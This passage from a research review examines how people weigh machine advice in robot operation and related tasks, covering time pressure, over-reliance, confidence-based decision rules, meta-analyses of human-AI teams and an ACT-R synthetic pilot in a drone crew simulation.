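The operators were also poor at spotting wrong advice. When they disagreed with the system, they switched to its answer about half the time if it was right and about 40% of the time if it was wrong. They switched mainly when they felt unsure, but their confidence was not a good guide to when they should switch. The first answers they called "definite" were right only 74% of the time, compared with 92.3% for the system.

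Hua and colleagues expected rushed participants to accept more of the system's mistakes, but found no significant difference. The test was weak because the system made only two mistakes at each viewing time. When the system was wrong, its advice cut the number of right answers by 44% with 2 seconds of viewing time and by 31% with 10 seconds.

Participants had limited time to look at the faces but could take as long as they liked to answer. They were like an operator who has driven two robots for six seconds each and can't try them again. Their task was less like having to decide before a robot hits something.

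### An aid that was no better than the people

*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) reports an experiment in which the machine's advice did not help. Forty-five novices searched X-ray images of bags for guns and knives, using the mouse to uncover a small part of each image at a time. Some had 5 seconds per bag and others had 10. Everyone searched half the bags alone and half with an aid that was right 85% of the time. They knew the aid could make mistakes but not how often.

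Participants were right on 88.3% of the bags when working alone and 86.3% with the aid (p = 0.012). Time pressure made a bigger difference. Participants with 10 seconds averaged 90.4% across both halves, and those with 5 seconds averaged 83.7%. The researchers found no sign that the 5-second group depended more on the aid.

The aid gave eight false alarms for every weapon it missed, and it made participants more willing to report a threat. It did not significantly change how well they could tell dangerous bags from safe ones. Participants also gave up sooner on bags without a weapon when they had the aid.

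Rieger and colleagues suggest that participants were sensible not to depend on an aid that was less accurate than they were. This is a good explanation for the 10-second group but not for the 5-second group. On a measure of the ability to tell dangerous bags from safe ones, the aid scored 2.59, people with 10 seconds scored 2.81 and people with 5 seconds scored 1.96. The 5-second group could have gained from trusting the aid more, and apparently didn't notice that time pressure had made them less accurate than the aid.

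The same could happen to an operator who learns to use a decision support system in calm conditions. If the operator judges better than the system in training, ignoring the system becomes a reasonable habit, but that habit may be wrong when a mission has 20 minutes left.

### Advice before or after the first answer

Designers can also choose when to show the advice. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) compared showing a recommendation along with the question and showing it only after the person had given a first answer. Participants played doctors who used a set of logical rules to prescribe medicine to sick aliens. A best answer scored 1, an acceptable but inferior one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The machine's recommendations averaged 0.70 and came with a short explanation.

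In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes each. Those under time pressure saw one clock for the whole session and another that suggested a limit of 60 seconds per puzzle. Over-reliance was defined as the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that participants adopted.

| Condition | Score | Seconds per puzzle | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice, no clock | 0.66 | 86 | – |
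| No advice, clock | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Advice first, no clock | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| Advice first, clock | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Advice after first answer, no clock | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| Advice after first answer, clock | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

The timing of the advice made no significant difference when there was no time pressure. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first were 14 seconds faster per puzzle and followed more bad recommendations, but their scores did not differ significantly from the others' scores.

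The better arrangement depends on how serious a mistake would be. At these speeds, a person under time pressure would earn about 22 points in 20 minutes with advice first, 17 with advice afterwards and 14 with no advice. Someone sorting a long queue of minor requests from robots should probably see the advice first. An operator choosing which robot to risk in a collapsing building makes far fewer choices, and it may be worth spending 14 seconds to reduce the chance of adopting a bad recommendation.

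Swaroop and colleagues also split participants by how much they over-relied on the machine. Those who over-relied less did better than both the machine and people without advice, with or without time pressure, while those who over-relied more mostly did not beat the machine. This result follows partly from how the groups were defined, because adopting bad recommendations lowers the score. However, people's behaviour in the first ten minutes predicted how they behaved in the next ten, so a system could identify likely over-reliers early and adapt to them. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under time pressure, over-reliers scored 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it.

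In an earlier experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a clock. After working under time pressure, they kept working quickly even when the clock was gone. Crews who train mainly at emergency speed may likewise decide quickly even when they have more time to think.

Participants could check a recommendation about a puzzle against the rules on the screen, but operators choosing between robots usually can't verify the advice this way. For example, they can't look up whether robot B really responds faster.

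### Advice on which robot needs help

A person operating several robots has to decide repeatedly which one to attend to. In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) tested whether software could make that choice better. Operators had eight minutes to collect 22 objects from a simulated building. They sent robots to the objects, corrected the robots' routes and helped them pick up the objects by finding a city on a map. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still inside at the end.

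In a first study, 16 people did best with four to six robots. With eight, they tended to send too many into the building and then run out of time to bring them back. They could have left two robots outside, but only three people did.

The researchers used these sessions to build a simulation of the operator and the robots, including how long operators took to help a robot, how the robots fared when left alone and how long operators took to pick the next one. They then searched for the best order of priorities in each minute of the mission. With 24 orders for each of the eight minutes, there were about 110 billion combinations, so the software searched by repeatedly altering and recombining the best plans found so far. The best plan it found gave low priority to sending robots in during the last three minutes. The simulation predicted that operators who followed this plan would score nearly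 three points more.

Twelve new operators then ran eight robots in three ways. In the manual version, they chose each robot themselves. In the guided version, the software highlighted the robots it recommended. In the automatic version, they pressed "Next" and the software chose. Scores did not differ significantly between the three versions (p = 0.609), and the automatic one had the lowest average. With 12 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, but it showed no sign of the large improvement the simulation had predicted.

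One reason was that operators took 1.6 seconds longer to help each robot in the automatic version than in the manual one. When they had not chosen the robot themselves, they sometimes had to work out what was happening to it first. In the simulation, who chose the robot had no effect on the rest of the operator's work.

A computer upgrade between the two studies also made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive, so operators found cities on the map in 15 seconds instead of 20. That difference was enough to make the original predictions inaccurate, and the researchers had to put the new times into the simulation before they could test it fairly.

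Operators' choices matched the software's recommendations about 50% of the time in the manual version and 60% in the guided one, so the highlighting influenced them only slightly. Nine of the 12 operators did not think the recommendations were ideal or important, but eight liked the guided version best, and several said it had drawn their attention to a robot they might have missed. Eight liked the automatic version least, although operators reported a lower workload with it.

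Crandall and colleagues conclude that such software should guide operators rather than dictate to them. The scores don't support that, since operators did no better with guidance than without it. The better argument is that the software's model can become wrong without anyone noticing, and an operator who is free to ignore the software can limit the damage. Unlike the timer that prompted operators in the 24-robot experiment, the software took account of what each robot was doing, but it was also easier to disrupt.

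A newer and more successful system, described in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025), suggests actions to a person supervising several drones in search and rescue. It uses a small set of human demonstrations to generate many realistic examples of how a person might act. In tests with human operators, its advice significantly improved performance over the baseline conditions. Basing advice on how people behave may help with the problem that made the earlier simulation fail, though the demonstrations could still become out of date if the equipment changes.

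### Why people reject good advice

The face matchers kept their own answers when a system they knew to be much more accurate disagreed. They may have underrated the system or overrated themselves. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky separated these explanations in a fact-checking experiment, reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, updated August 2026).

Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned more for accurate answers. For some statements, they also saw the probability that the statement was true, as estimated by OpenAI's GPT-4o without web access. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities to be well calibrated.

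People judging whether statements were true were right 68.9% of the time alone and 72.3% of the time with the machine's estimate of the probability. The machine alone was right 73.3% of the time. People improved on the machine when its estimate was close to 50%. At 50%, they were right 62% of the time. But when the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had followed the machine.

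To find out why, the researchers estimated how much weight people gave to each source. In a simplified version of their model, a person combines the two as follows:

final odds = (own odds)^c × (machine's odds)^b

The odds are the chance that an answer is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. If both sources are well calibrated and independent, c and b should both be 1. Suppose an operator's own driving suggests a 70% chance that robot A is better, and the machine gives robot B an 80% chance. The operator's own odds for A are 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, and the machine's are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The table shows the result of combining these odds using the weights from this experiment and from an earlier one with radiologists.

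| Who is deciding | Weight on own evidence (c) | Weight on the machine (b) | Final belief in A | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal judge | 1 | 1 | 37% | B |
| Fact-checking participants | 1.6 | 0.8 | 56% | A |
| Radiologists | 0.87 | 0.26 | 59% | A |

The fact-checkers and the radiologists would both wrongly choose A, but for different reasons. The fact-checkers gave the machine slightly too little weight and their own evidence far too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for giving the machine the right weight. The radiologists gave their own evidence about the right weight but gave the machine too little.

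Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overestimate themselves and are more open to it. This is only a hypothesis based on two groups doing different tasks, but it matters for training because an overconfident operator needs to see how often their own choices were wrong, while one who distrusts the machine needs to see how often its advice was right.

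People also made less effort when the machine was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement it rated as certainly true than on one it rated at 50%. The effect on the quality of their own evidence was small, and mostly limited to statements the machine rated as probably false. It could be larger in teleoperation, where an operator learns about a robot only by testing it. An operator who has already seen a confident recommendation may skip the sharp turns that would reveal a delay.

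The best policy in the experiment was to let the machine decide when it was confident and give the remaining statements to people. This achieved 74.9% when people saw the machine's probability and 74.7% when they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nearly all the benefit came from dividing the statements between the machine and people rather than from the machine's advice.

As models improve, giving people the final say sacrifices more accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, was right on 86.4% of the statements when it could search the web. The researchers predict that accuracy would fall to 83.0% if people saw its probabilities and made every decision. With the best division of cases, people would decide about 14% of them and the model the rest, and accuracy would reach 86.7%. Both predictions come from calculations rather than a new experiment, and they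 assume that people would treat the new model's probabilities as they treated the old one's. The model's measured accuracy is also too low because some answers in the database are faulty or ambiguous, which explained 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers checked.

### What hundreds of experiments found

The fact-checking result is typical. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, measuring differences in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scores. People with a machine did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two partners working alone by 0.23, so on average there was no complementarity. For tasks that required choosing between set options, the shortfall was 0.27.

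The combination's performance depended most on which partner was better alone. When the person was better, the combination beat both partners by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the machine was better, the combination did worse than the machine alone by 0.54. In more than 95% of the combinations studied, the person made the final decision.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with three tasks from one set of experiments, and two of them show the contrast clearly. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the machine 73%, and people with the machine's advice 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the machine 73%, and the two together 69%. The researchers explain the difference by proposing that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. This fits the evidence from human pairs,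 where a joint decision depends on how well each partner's confidence tracks their accuracy.

In the same analysis, showing people the machine's confidence made no significant difference, and neither did explanations. This weakens the case for relying on confidence scores to tell operators when to accept a recommendation. The scores could still be useful, because some of the machines may have had uninformative ones, and people may have given informative ones too little weight. A rule such as maximum confidence slating would use the score without relying on the operator to weigh it.

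The shortfall reappeared in a much larger and newer body of work. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the 2024 analysis. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better partner by 0.35. There had been some reason to think the shortfall was fading, because, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out, the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023.

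The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. Results also varied widely between experiments, so the average poorly predicts the result for any particular robot. In this analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Dividing the task between the person and the AI was associated with better results by both standards, but those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

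### What the operator knows and the machine doesn't

On accuracy alone, these results favour giving the decision to the better partner, but there are still good reasons to leave the final say with a person. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) list several in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*: someone has to be accountable when the stakes are high, machines handle unfamiliar situations badly, and they often can't use the unwritten knowledge people gain from experience.

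The last two reasons apply strongly to robots in the field. A decision support system might compare two robots by their recorded delays, battery levels and speeds. The operator may also know that one robot's track slipped on the last run, or that a fire crew is about to flood the tunnel. If nobody has given the system that information, its confidence won't reflect it. Crandall and colleagues' scroll wheel shows that even a small unrecorded change can make a model's predictions wrong.

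Averages across experiments may understate the value of this knowledge, because in many laboratory tasks the person and the machine are given much the same picture or text, and nothing unexpected happens to the equipment. A machine's record under those conditions is also a poor guide to its accuracy in a building unlike any it has been used in.

But having the final say helps only if operators use it when they have information the machine lacks. The face matchers had none, and most of their remaining errors came from trusting a brief impression over the machine's more accurate advice. An operator who overrides a recommendation because the cable snagged in that passage an hour ago is adding information, whereas one who does so because the other robot felt quicker may only be repeating the machine's comparison less accurately.

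## Does a machine work as an equal partner?

A machine can probably work as an equal partner if its confidence ratings are informative, but the evidence comes from a simulated machine. In the first experiment to apply maximum confidence slating (MCS) to a person and a machine choosing between robots, MCS did better than people who saw the machine's advice and then decided for themselves. However, the researchers simulated the machine using other people's confidence ratings, gave it no information about the robots, and set its accuracy close to that of its human partners.

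The experiment that Nguyen and colleagues published in August 2025 grew out of a conjecture about an earlier finding. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy had found that showing people a machine's confidence helped them judge when to trust it but did not improve the joint decisions. In 2024, Bhattacharyya and colleagues suspected that this was because the person still had the final say, so the more confident answer was not always chosen. People have the final say in most research, including many of the studies listed in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026). The experiment compares this arrangement with MCS on the same choices.

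### Three answers to every choice

The researchers recruited 100 people through Prolific and kept the 80 who passed the accuracy and attention checks used with the human pairs. Each person drove two simulated robots, chose the one with the shorter control delay and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The screen then showed the machine's choice and its confidence on the same scale. The person could keep their answer or switch, and anyone who switched gave a new rating. A session of 100 trials took about an hour.

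Each trial therefore gives three answers to compare. The person's first answer shows how well people do alone, and their final answer shows how well they do with advice. The third comes from MCS, which takes the answer of whichever partner was more confident.

Nguyen and colleagues don't say how they handled ties or whether MCS used people's first or revised ratings. The choice of ratings matters because once someone has switched to the machine's answer, there is no disagreement for the rule to resolve.

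### How the researchers built the machine

The machine's ratings came from 100 drivers who had done the task without advice. The researchers made an informative version from drivers with an AUROC2 of at least 0.65, whose ratings helped to separate their right answers from their wrong ones, and an uninformative version from drivers with an AUROC2 of 0.55 or less. Forty-two participants worked with the informative version and 38 with the uninformative one.

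For each of the five differences in delay, the researchers separated the drivers' ratings for right answers from those for wrong answers. The machine answered correctly 70% of the time. The software gave each of its answers a rating drawn at random from the drivers' ratings for the same difference in delay, using the ratings for right answers when the machine was right and those for wrong answers when it was wrong. The invented figures below show how the draw works for one difference in delay.

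| Rating | Drawn after a right answer | Drawn after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (highest) | 35% | 15% |
| 3 | 35% | 25% |
| 2 | 20% | 35% |
| 1 (lowest) | 10% | 25% |

A machine that draws from these sets has an AUROC2 of about 0.68. In the uninformative version, the two columns would be nearly the same, so an answer with a confidence rating of 4 would be hardly more likely to be correct than one with a rating of 1.

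Mixing several people's ratings can make them less informative. If one driver uses only 3s and 4s and another only 1s and 2s, each driver's ratings may distinguish right decisions from wrong ones well, but a rating in the mixture partly reflects which driver gave it. Nguyen and colleagues report the cut-offs they used to select the drivers, but not the score each finished machine achieved.

### How the advice changed people's answers

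People made better changes with the informative machine, even though both versions were equally accurate.

| Share of all changes | Informative machine | Uninformative machine |
|---|---|---|
| From wrong to right | 42.5% | 28.4% |
| From right to wrong | 11.0% | 25.6% |

With only two robots to choose from, every switch either corrects a mistake or makes one, so each column should add up to 100%, but both add up to about 54%. The researchers may have counted a new confidence rating as a switch, or given people who never switched a score of zero on both measures. If the missing part doesn't affect the ratio of corrections to mistakes, about 80% of the switches made with the informative machine were corrections, compared with 53% for the uninformative one.

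Switching at random to an equally accurate partner's answer would help about half the time, which is roughly what happened with the uninformative machine. The 80% suggests that people with the informative machine noticed its ratings and deferred to it mainly when those ratings were high. This is more hopeful than the average across many experiments, in which Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from showing people a machine's confidence.

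The paper reports that both differences between the machines are significant. If the margins printed beside the percentages are standard errors, the difference in harmful changes is clearly significant, at 2.9 standard errors, but the difference in helpful changes is 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether people did better when they used the rating scale in the same way as the machine. They measured the mismatch with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of ratings have the same distribution and grows as they differ. If P and Q are the two distributions and M is their average, the formula is:

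JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution differs from another. Suppose a person gives the ratings 1 to 4 on 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of trials, and the machine gives them on 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Their average is 25% for each rating and the divergence is 0.15, on a scale where 1 means the two never use the same rating.

People whose ratings differed more from the machine's made less accurate final choices, and this mismatch accounted for 18% of the variation in accuracy among the 80 participants. This doesn't show that matching the scales would help, because the researchers never adjusted a machine's ratings to suit its partner. They also analysed both versions of the machine together, so the link may arise because the uninformative version both differed more from people's ratings and gave worse advice.

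### MCS against the person's final choice

When the person and the machine disagreed, people's final choices were more accurate than their first ones. MCS was more accurate still (t = 8.52, p < 0.001). An earlier workshop paper, *Is Confidence All You Need?* (Nguyen, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025), reported the same advantage. Its study also had 100 participants and probably used the same data, so it doesn't count as a second confirmation.

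The size of the advantage is hard to establish. Nguyen and colleagues give an accuracy of 64.28% for MCS with the informative machine when they compare it with people's final choices (60.24%), but 74.95% when they compare it with MCS with the uninformative machine (70.47%). They don't say which trials any of these figures cover.

The simplest explanation is that the lower pair of figures covers only disagreements and the higher pair covers all trials. People had to get at least 65% of their answers right to stay in the sample, so an average of 60.24% after helpful advice can't cover every trial. This explanation also roughly accounts for the 74.95% in the paper. Two partners who are each right 70% of the time and make unrelated mistakes disagree on 42 choices in 100. If they settle 64.28% of those correctly, they add 27 right answers to the 49 they share, for a total of 76%.

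On this reading, most of the benefit came from the advice rather than the rule. People would have started at about 50% on disagreements, reached 60% after seeing the machine's answer and gained another 4 points from MCS. Taking the final decision away from the operator would add less than 2 points over all choices.

However, the t value of 8.52 doesn't fit a lead of 4 points. The test's 4,828 degrees of freedom imply about 2,415 disagreements under each method. If the test compared individual right and wrong answers, a 4-point lead would give a t value of about 3, and a t value of 8.52 would need a lead of about 12 points.

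It is also possible that the text attaches some figures to the wrong conditions. People's final choices might have scored 60.24% with the uninformative machine and 64.28% with the informative one, and MCS 70.47% and 74.95% respectively. That would put MCS about 10 points ahead on disagreements, closer to the gap the t value implies. But MCS would then have settled 70% of disagreements correctly with a machine whose ratings carried almost no information. That is hard to believe, because the expected figure is about 60% when only one partner's ratings are informative.

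It is unclear which trials the figures cover, because no interpretation fits all the numbers. The direction of the result is more certain than its size, but the test treats the disagreements as independent even though they came from only 80 people.

### Following the partner with the better record

Nguyen and colleagues also compared MCS with a Thompson sampling bandit, a method that learns from experience whether to adopt the person's answer or the machine's. Like a gambler facing two slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts, the method has to balance trying both options against choosing the one that has done better so far.

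In its standard form, Thompson sampling keeps a count of each partner's right and wrong answers. For a partner with s right answers and f wrong ones, it represents the partner's likely accuracy by a bell-like curve called a Beta(s + 1, f + 1) distribution. On each new choice it works as follows:

1. Draw one number at random from each partner's curve.
2. Adopt the answer of the partner with the higher number.
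3. Find out whether the answer was right, and update the counts.

Suppose the person has been right 7 times out of 10 and the machine 6 times out of 10. The curves overlap a lot, so the method follows the person only about two times in three. As the record grows, the curves narrow and the method settles on the better partner.

MCS also beat the bandit (t = 4.74, p < 0.001). The paper concludes that confidence on each trial predicts accuracy better than overall performance does. The comparison can't support this general conclusion, because the researchers had made the two partners about equally accurate, so a method based on past performance had almost nothing to learn. If one partner were right 85% of the time and the other 65%, the better one would be right in about three quarters of their disagreements. A bandit would soon learn to follow that partner and then settle more disagreements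 correctly than MCS did on either reading of the figures.

The bandit's result is also puzzling. Its gap to MCS has a smaller t value than that of people's final choices, which suggests that the bandit did better than people did. But a method that only counted past successes should have been right in about half of the disagreements, well below 60%. Nguyen and colleagues may have given the bandit more information, such as the ratings, but they don't describe their version of it.

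MCS does have a practical advantage over any bandit, because it needs no feedback, and operators seldom learn whether they chose the better robot.

### When the machine's ratings are uninformative

MCS lost its advantage with the uninformative machine. The researchers formed virtual pairs by matching the machine's trials with those of every participant who had faced the same difference in delay. They compared MCS with the better member of each pair, which they had not done for the informative machine. The better member slightly outperformed MCS.

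The paper reports this result as t(1716) = −1.15, p < 0.001, but that t value gives a p-value of about 0.25. If the t value is correct, the experiment shows no reliable difference between MCS and the better member. The human-pair paper contains a similar mismatch.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that pairing people with a poorly calibrated machine "hurts performance instead of helping the team", but their other figures suggest that it made little difference. If the 70.47% for MCS covers all trials, it is about what either partner would have scored alone. In the advice setting, the uninformative machine led to nearly as many harmful changes as helpful ones.

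They explain the failure by the machine's "inappropriately high confidence", which let its wrong answers override the person's right ones. Any uninformative ratings would sometimes cause this, because a wrong answer would be as likely to receive a 4 as a right one. It would happen more often if the drivers behind the uninformative version also tended to give high ratings, but the paper doesn't report their average ratings. The difference between high ratings and uninformative ones matters in practice because a designer can easily lower a machine's ratings, but that won't make them informative.

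### The two experiments compared

The August experiment used nearly the same task as Nguyen and colleagues had used with pairs of people.

| | Two people | Person and simulated machine |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 80 | 80 |
| Second partner | Another participant, matched afterwards | Software using earlier participants' ratings |
| Saw the partner's answer? | No | Yes, after a first answer |
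| Difference in accuracy | 0 to 11 points | Small: machine fixed at 70%, people held near 70% |
| Main comparison | MCS beat the better member (t = 8.36) | MCS beat the person's final choice (t = 8.52) |
| Informative partner or partners | MCS beat the better member when one or both were informative | MCS beat the person's final choice |
| Uninformative partner or partners | Better member beat MCS when both were uninformative (t = 6.08) | Better member slightly ahead of MCS (t = 1.15, probably not significant) |

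The two main results come from different tests. The human-pair experiment tested whether MCS beats the better partner working alone, which is the test for complementarity. The machine experiment mainly tested whether MCS beats a person who has seen the machine's advice, and MCS could pass that test without doing better than the machine alone. If the 74.95% figure covers all trials, MCS with the informative machine did reach complementarity, since both partners were right about 70% of the time, but the paper reports no test of this.

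Nguyen and colleagues also use a looser definition of complementarity, which requires a joint method to be at least as accurate as either partner. A pair that only equals its better member would qualify, even though adding the second partner would not have improved accuracy.

Uninformative ratings may also have done more damage in the machine experiment. Pairs of people in which only one member's ratings were informative still beat their better member. Some participants paired with the uninformative machine gave informative ratings themselves, so one might expect a modest gain on average, but at 70.47% there was hardly any. The machine may have given higher ratings than its partners and so won too many disagreements, which would support the researchers' explanation.

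### Why this doesn't compare people with machines

These experiments differed not only in the partner but also in what participants saw and what the researchers measured, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the partner. More importantly, the machine lacked most of the properties that distinguish real machines from people.

The simulated machine perceived nothing, and its answers depended on the researchers' setting of 70%, so a clumsy drive that hid the delay from the person had no effect on them. A real decision support system would have to estimate the delays from video, commands or sensor readings, and it would make mistakes when those were poor. The paper lists as a limitation that the person and the machine are assumed to receive the same information. In fact, the machine's mistakes were unrelated to anything the person saw, which is the best possible case for a second opinion.

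*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines this issue in theory, separating how much a person's knowledge overlaps with an AI's from how capable the AI is. When the overlap is small, even imperfect people benefit from the AI's advice, but they have less to gain as it grows. If two partners were each right 70% of the time and settled 64% of their disagreements correctly, their accuracy would rise by 6 points if they disagreed on 42 choices in 100, but by 3 points if they disagreed on 21. A system watching the same jerky video as the operator could easily share enough of the operator's mistakes to halve their disagreements in this way.

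The machine was also about as accurate as its partners, which is when MCS helps most. Among pairs of people, the benefit disappeared once their accuracy differed by more than 8 points. Real systems are seldom so well matched to their operators. In this simulator, software that recorded the time of each key press and of the robot's response could probably measure the delay almost perfectly, and the person would have little to add. If such a system were right 95% of the time and the operator 70%, the system would be right in 89% of their disagreements. MCS would be less accurate than the system alone unless it picked the right answer in at least 89% of those cases. It is unclear whether the researchers fixed the machine's accuracy at 70% for every difficulty. If they did, the machine was better than people on the hardest trials and worse on the easiest.

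The machine's confidence ratings came from people doing the same task, so a 3 from the machine meant roughly the same as a 3 from its human partner. MCS requires such a common scale, and the researchers got one without converting a machine's probabilities into human terms.

Finally, no group received the same advice presented as another person's, so it is unclear whether people give way more or less readily to a machine than to a colleague. The participants also kept control of their final answer, so they had no reason to exaggerate their confidence. If the higher rating decided the answer, an operator who knew this could keep control by rating every choice 4.

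The experiment is therefore best read as a test of how much informative ratings help. The simulation suited this purpose because its two versions had the same accuracy and differed mainly in their ratings, a degree of control that no real system would allow.

### Experiments with real models

Nguyen and colleagues planned to work next with systems that learn the task or are already trained. On a personal website, Nguyen describes research on joint decisions with an emphasis on "metacognitive intelligence systems" based on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The team does not appear to have since published a robot experiment with a machine partner that had learned the task.

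*Careful Judge* (2026), the nearest work from that year, uses a real model but a simulated person. The model, Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, processes images and text. It receives an image, an instruction and a description of the available tools, then makes a yes-or-no decision about dispatching a robot. Its confidence comes from the scores it computes for the two answers. If "yes" scores 1.5 higher than "no", for example, the standard conversion gives "yes" a probability of 82%. Unlike the simulated machine's ratings, this confidence depends on the particular image and instruction.

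A method called CARE then decides when to request a human answer. With a target of at most 5% risk in the combined decisions, it requested one in about half of the cases, and the risk averaged just under 5%. The model alone was much less reliable, and in one set of runs its recent risk was still 21.4% after 500 cases.

No operator took part in the test. The "human" answers were the benchmark's reference answers, which count as correct in the test, so asking for help always produced the right decision. The drivers in the delay task were right about 70% of the time. A system that asks such a partner for help also has to judge whether the partner's answer is better than its own.

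The closest evidence on real people working with a real model comes from outside robotics. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the best policy used the model's decision when the model was confident and left the uncertain cases to people. That policy depends only on the model's confidence, whereas MCS would compare it with the person's. People in that experiment overrated their own evidence, so MCS would probably have chosen their answer in some disagreements where it should have chosen the model's.

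## How do crews with a machine member compare with all-human crews?

A crew with one machine member can match a crew of human novices in overall results, though it tends to work less smoothly. In the most detailed comparison, a machine piloted a simulated drone alongside two people. These crews scored about as well on their missions as crews of three novices, but they spent longer on each target and volunteered less information. Both kinds of crew did much worse than crews with a well-trained human pilot.

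Like the pairs who split driving and sensor work, these crews divided the work and did not pool their judgements. A crew member must be able to tell the others what they need to know before they need it, which the choice experiments didn't require.

### The aircraft simulation

Since the late 1990s, Nancy Cooke and her colleagues in Arizona have studied crews in a simulated ground station for a remotely piloted aircraft. Three people control one aircraft and photograph targets on the ground. The navigator plans the route, the pilot flies and the photographer works the camera. A mission lasts up to 40 minutes and usually has 11 or 12 targets.

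Each photograph takes three exchanges:

1. The navigator tells the pilot which point comes next and what limits on speed and altitude apply there.
2. The pilot and the photographer agree on a speed and altitude that suit the camera.
3. The photographer tells the others whether the picture is good, so that the aircraft can move on.

A late message delays the whole crew. The photographer can have the camera ready if the pilot reports the altitude during the approach, but if the photographer has to ask for it, the aircraft may reach the target before the pilot answers.

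The crews communicate by typing. The laboratory used to let them talk, but it switched to text partly because the machine pilot could handle text better than speech. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016), the project's final report, describes a test of the change with 20 all-human crews. On average, people read a text message 10.5 seconds after a crewmate sent it. Crews who talked scored higher on every mission, but the difference was not significant. If that advantage is real, typing slightly handicapped the human crews in later comparisons with crews that included the machine.

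### A pilot modelled on human thinking

The US Air Force Research Laboratory built the machine pilot, known as the synthetic teammate. The pilot used ACT-R, a software framework that represents human thinking as a set of modules for functions such as vision, memory and movement. It had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. It read its crewmates' messages, replied to them and flew the aircraft without supervision.

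The machine pilot could not handle the full range of ordinary messages, so the researchers gave its crewmates templates to follow, such as "The next waypoint is TKE. It is a target." They warned the crewmates that the pilot would probably not recognise "haere" as a misspelling of the waypoint "H-area". They also advised them to put everything about a waypoint into one message, because the pilot might apply an instruction that arrived between separate messages to the wrong place.

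McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018), in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, compared three kinds of crew, with ten of each. One kind had the machine as pilot and another had a human novice. In the third, an experimenter flew, following a script for passing on information and asking for it at the right time. Novices filled all the other seats. Every crew flew five missions. The final report gives the averages:

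| Measure | Machine pilot | Novice pilot | Experimenter as pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Target-processing efficiency | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

Crews start each mission with 1,000 points and lose some for missed targets, slow progress and time with an alarm or warning showing. Target-processing efficiency also starts at 1,000. A crew loses one point for each second within range of the target and 200 points for failing to photograph it. The 46-point gap between the machine and novice crews could therefore mean 46 extra seconds at each target, or fewer extra seconds and more missed photographs.

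The mission scores of the machine and novice crews did not differ significantly (p = 0.178), but there were so few crews that the true difference could plausibly be anything from a small lead for the novices to a lead of more than 100 points for the machine crews.

In four of its 50 missions, the machine stopped responding to its crewmates. The researchers treated those scores as missing and estimated them statistically. That makes sense for studying teamwork with a working machine, but a real crew would have lost those missions. If the estimates were close to the average, counting the four missions as zero would lower the machine crews' score to about 270, still above the novices'. It is more worrying that the machine crews' scores fell between the first mission and the last, while the experimenter's crews improved.

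The machine flew much better with software crewmates than with human ones. As a pilot, it averaged 889 points in 120 test runs with simple software in the other two seats, but only 608 with human crewmates. Human novices averaged 767 as pilots. A designer who had tested the machine only with other software would have expected it to outperform the people it replaced.

### Waiting to be asked

The researchers distinguish pushing information (offering it unprompted) from pulling it (asking for it). All-human crews usually push more and pull less as they gain experience, because members learn what the others will need. Novice crews made 14.2 inquiries about each other's status in the first mission and 7.4 in the last. Crews with the machine pilot made about as many in the last mission as in the first.

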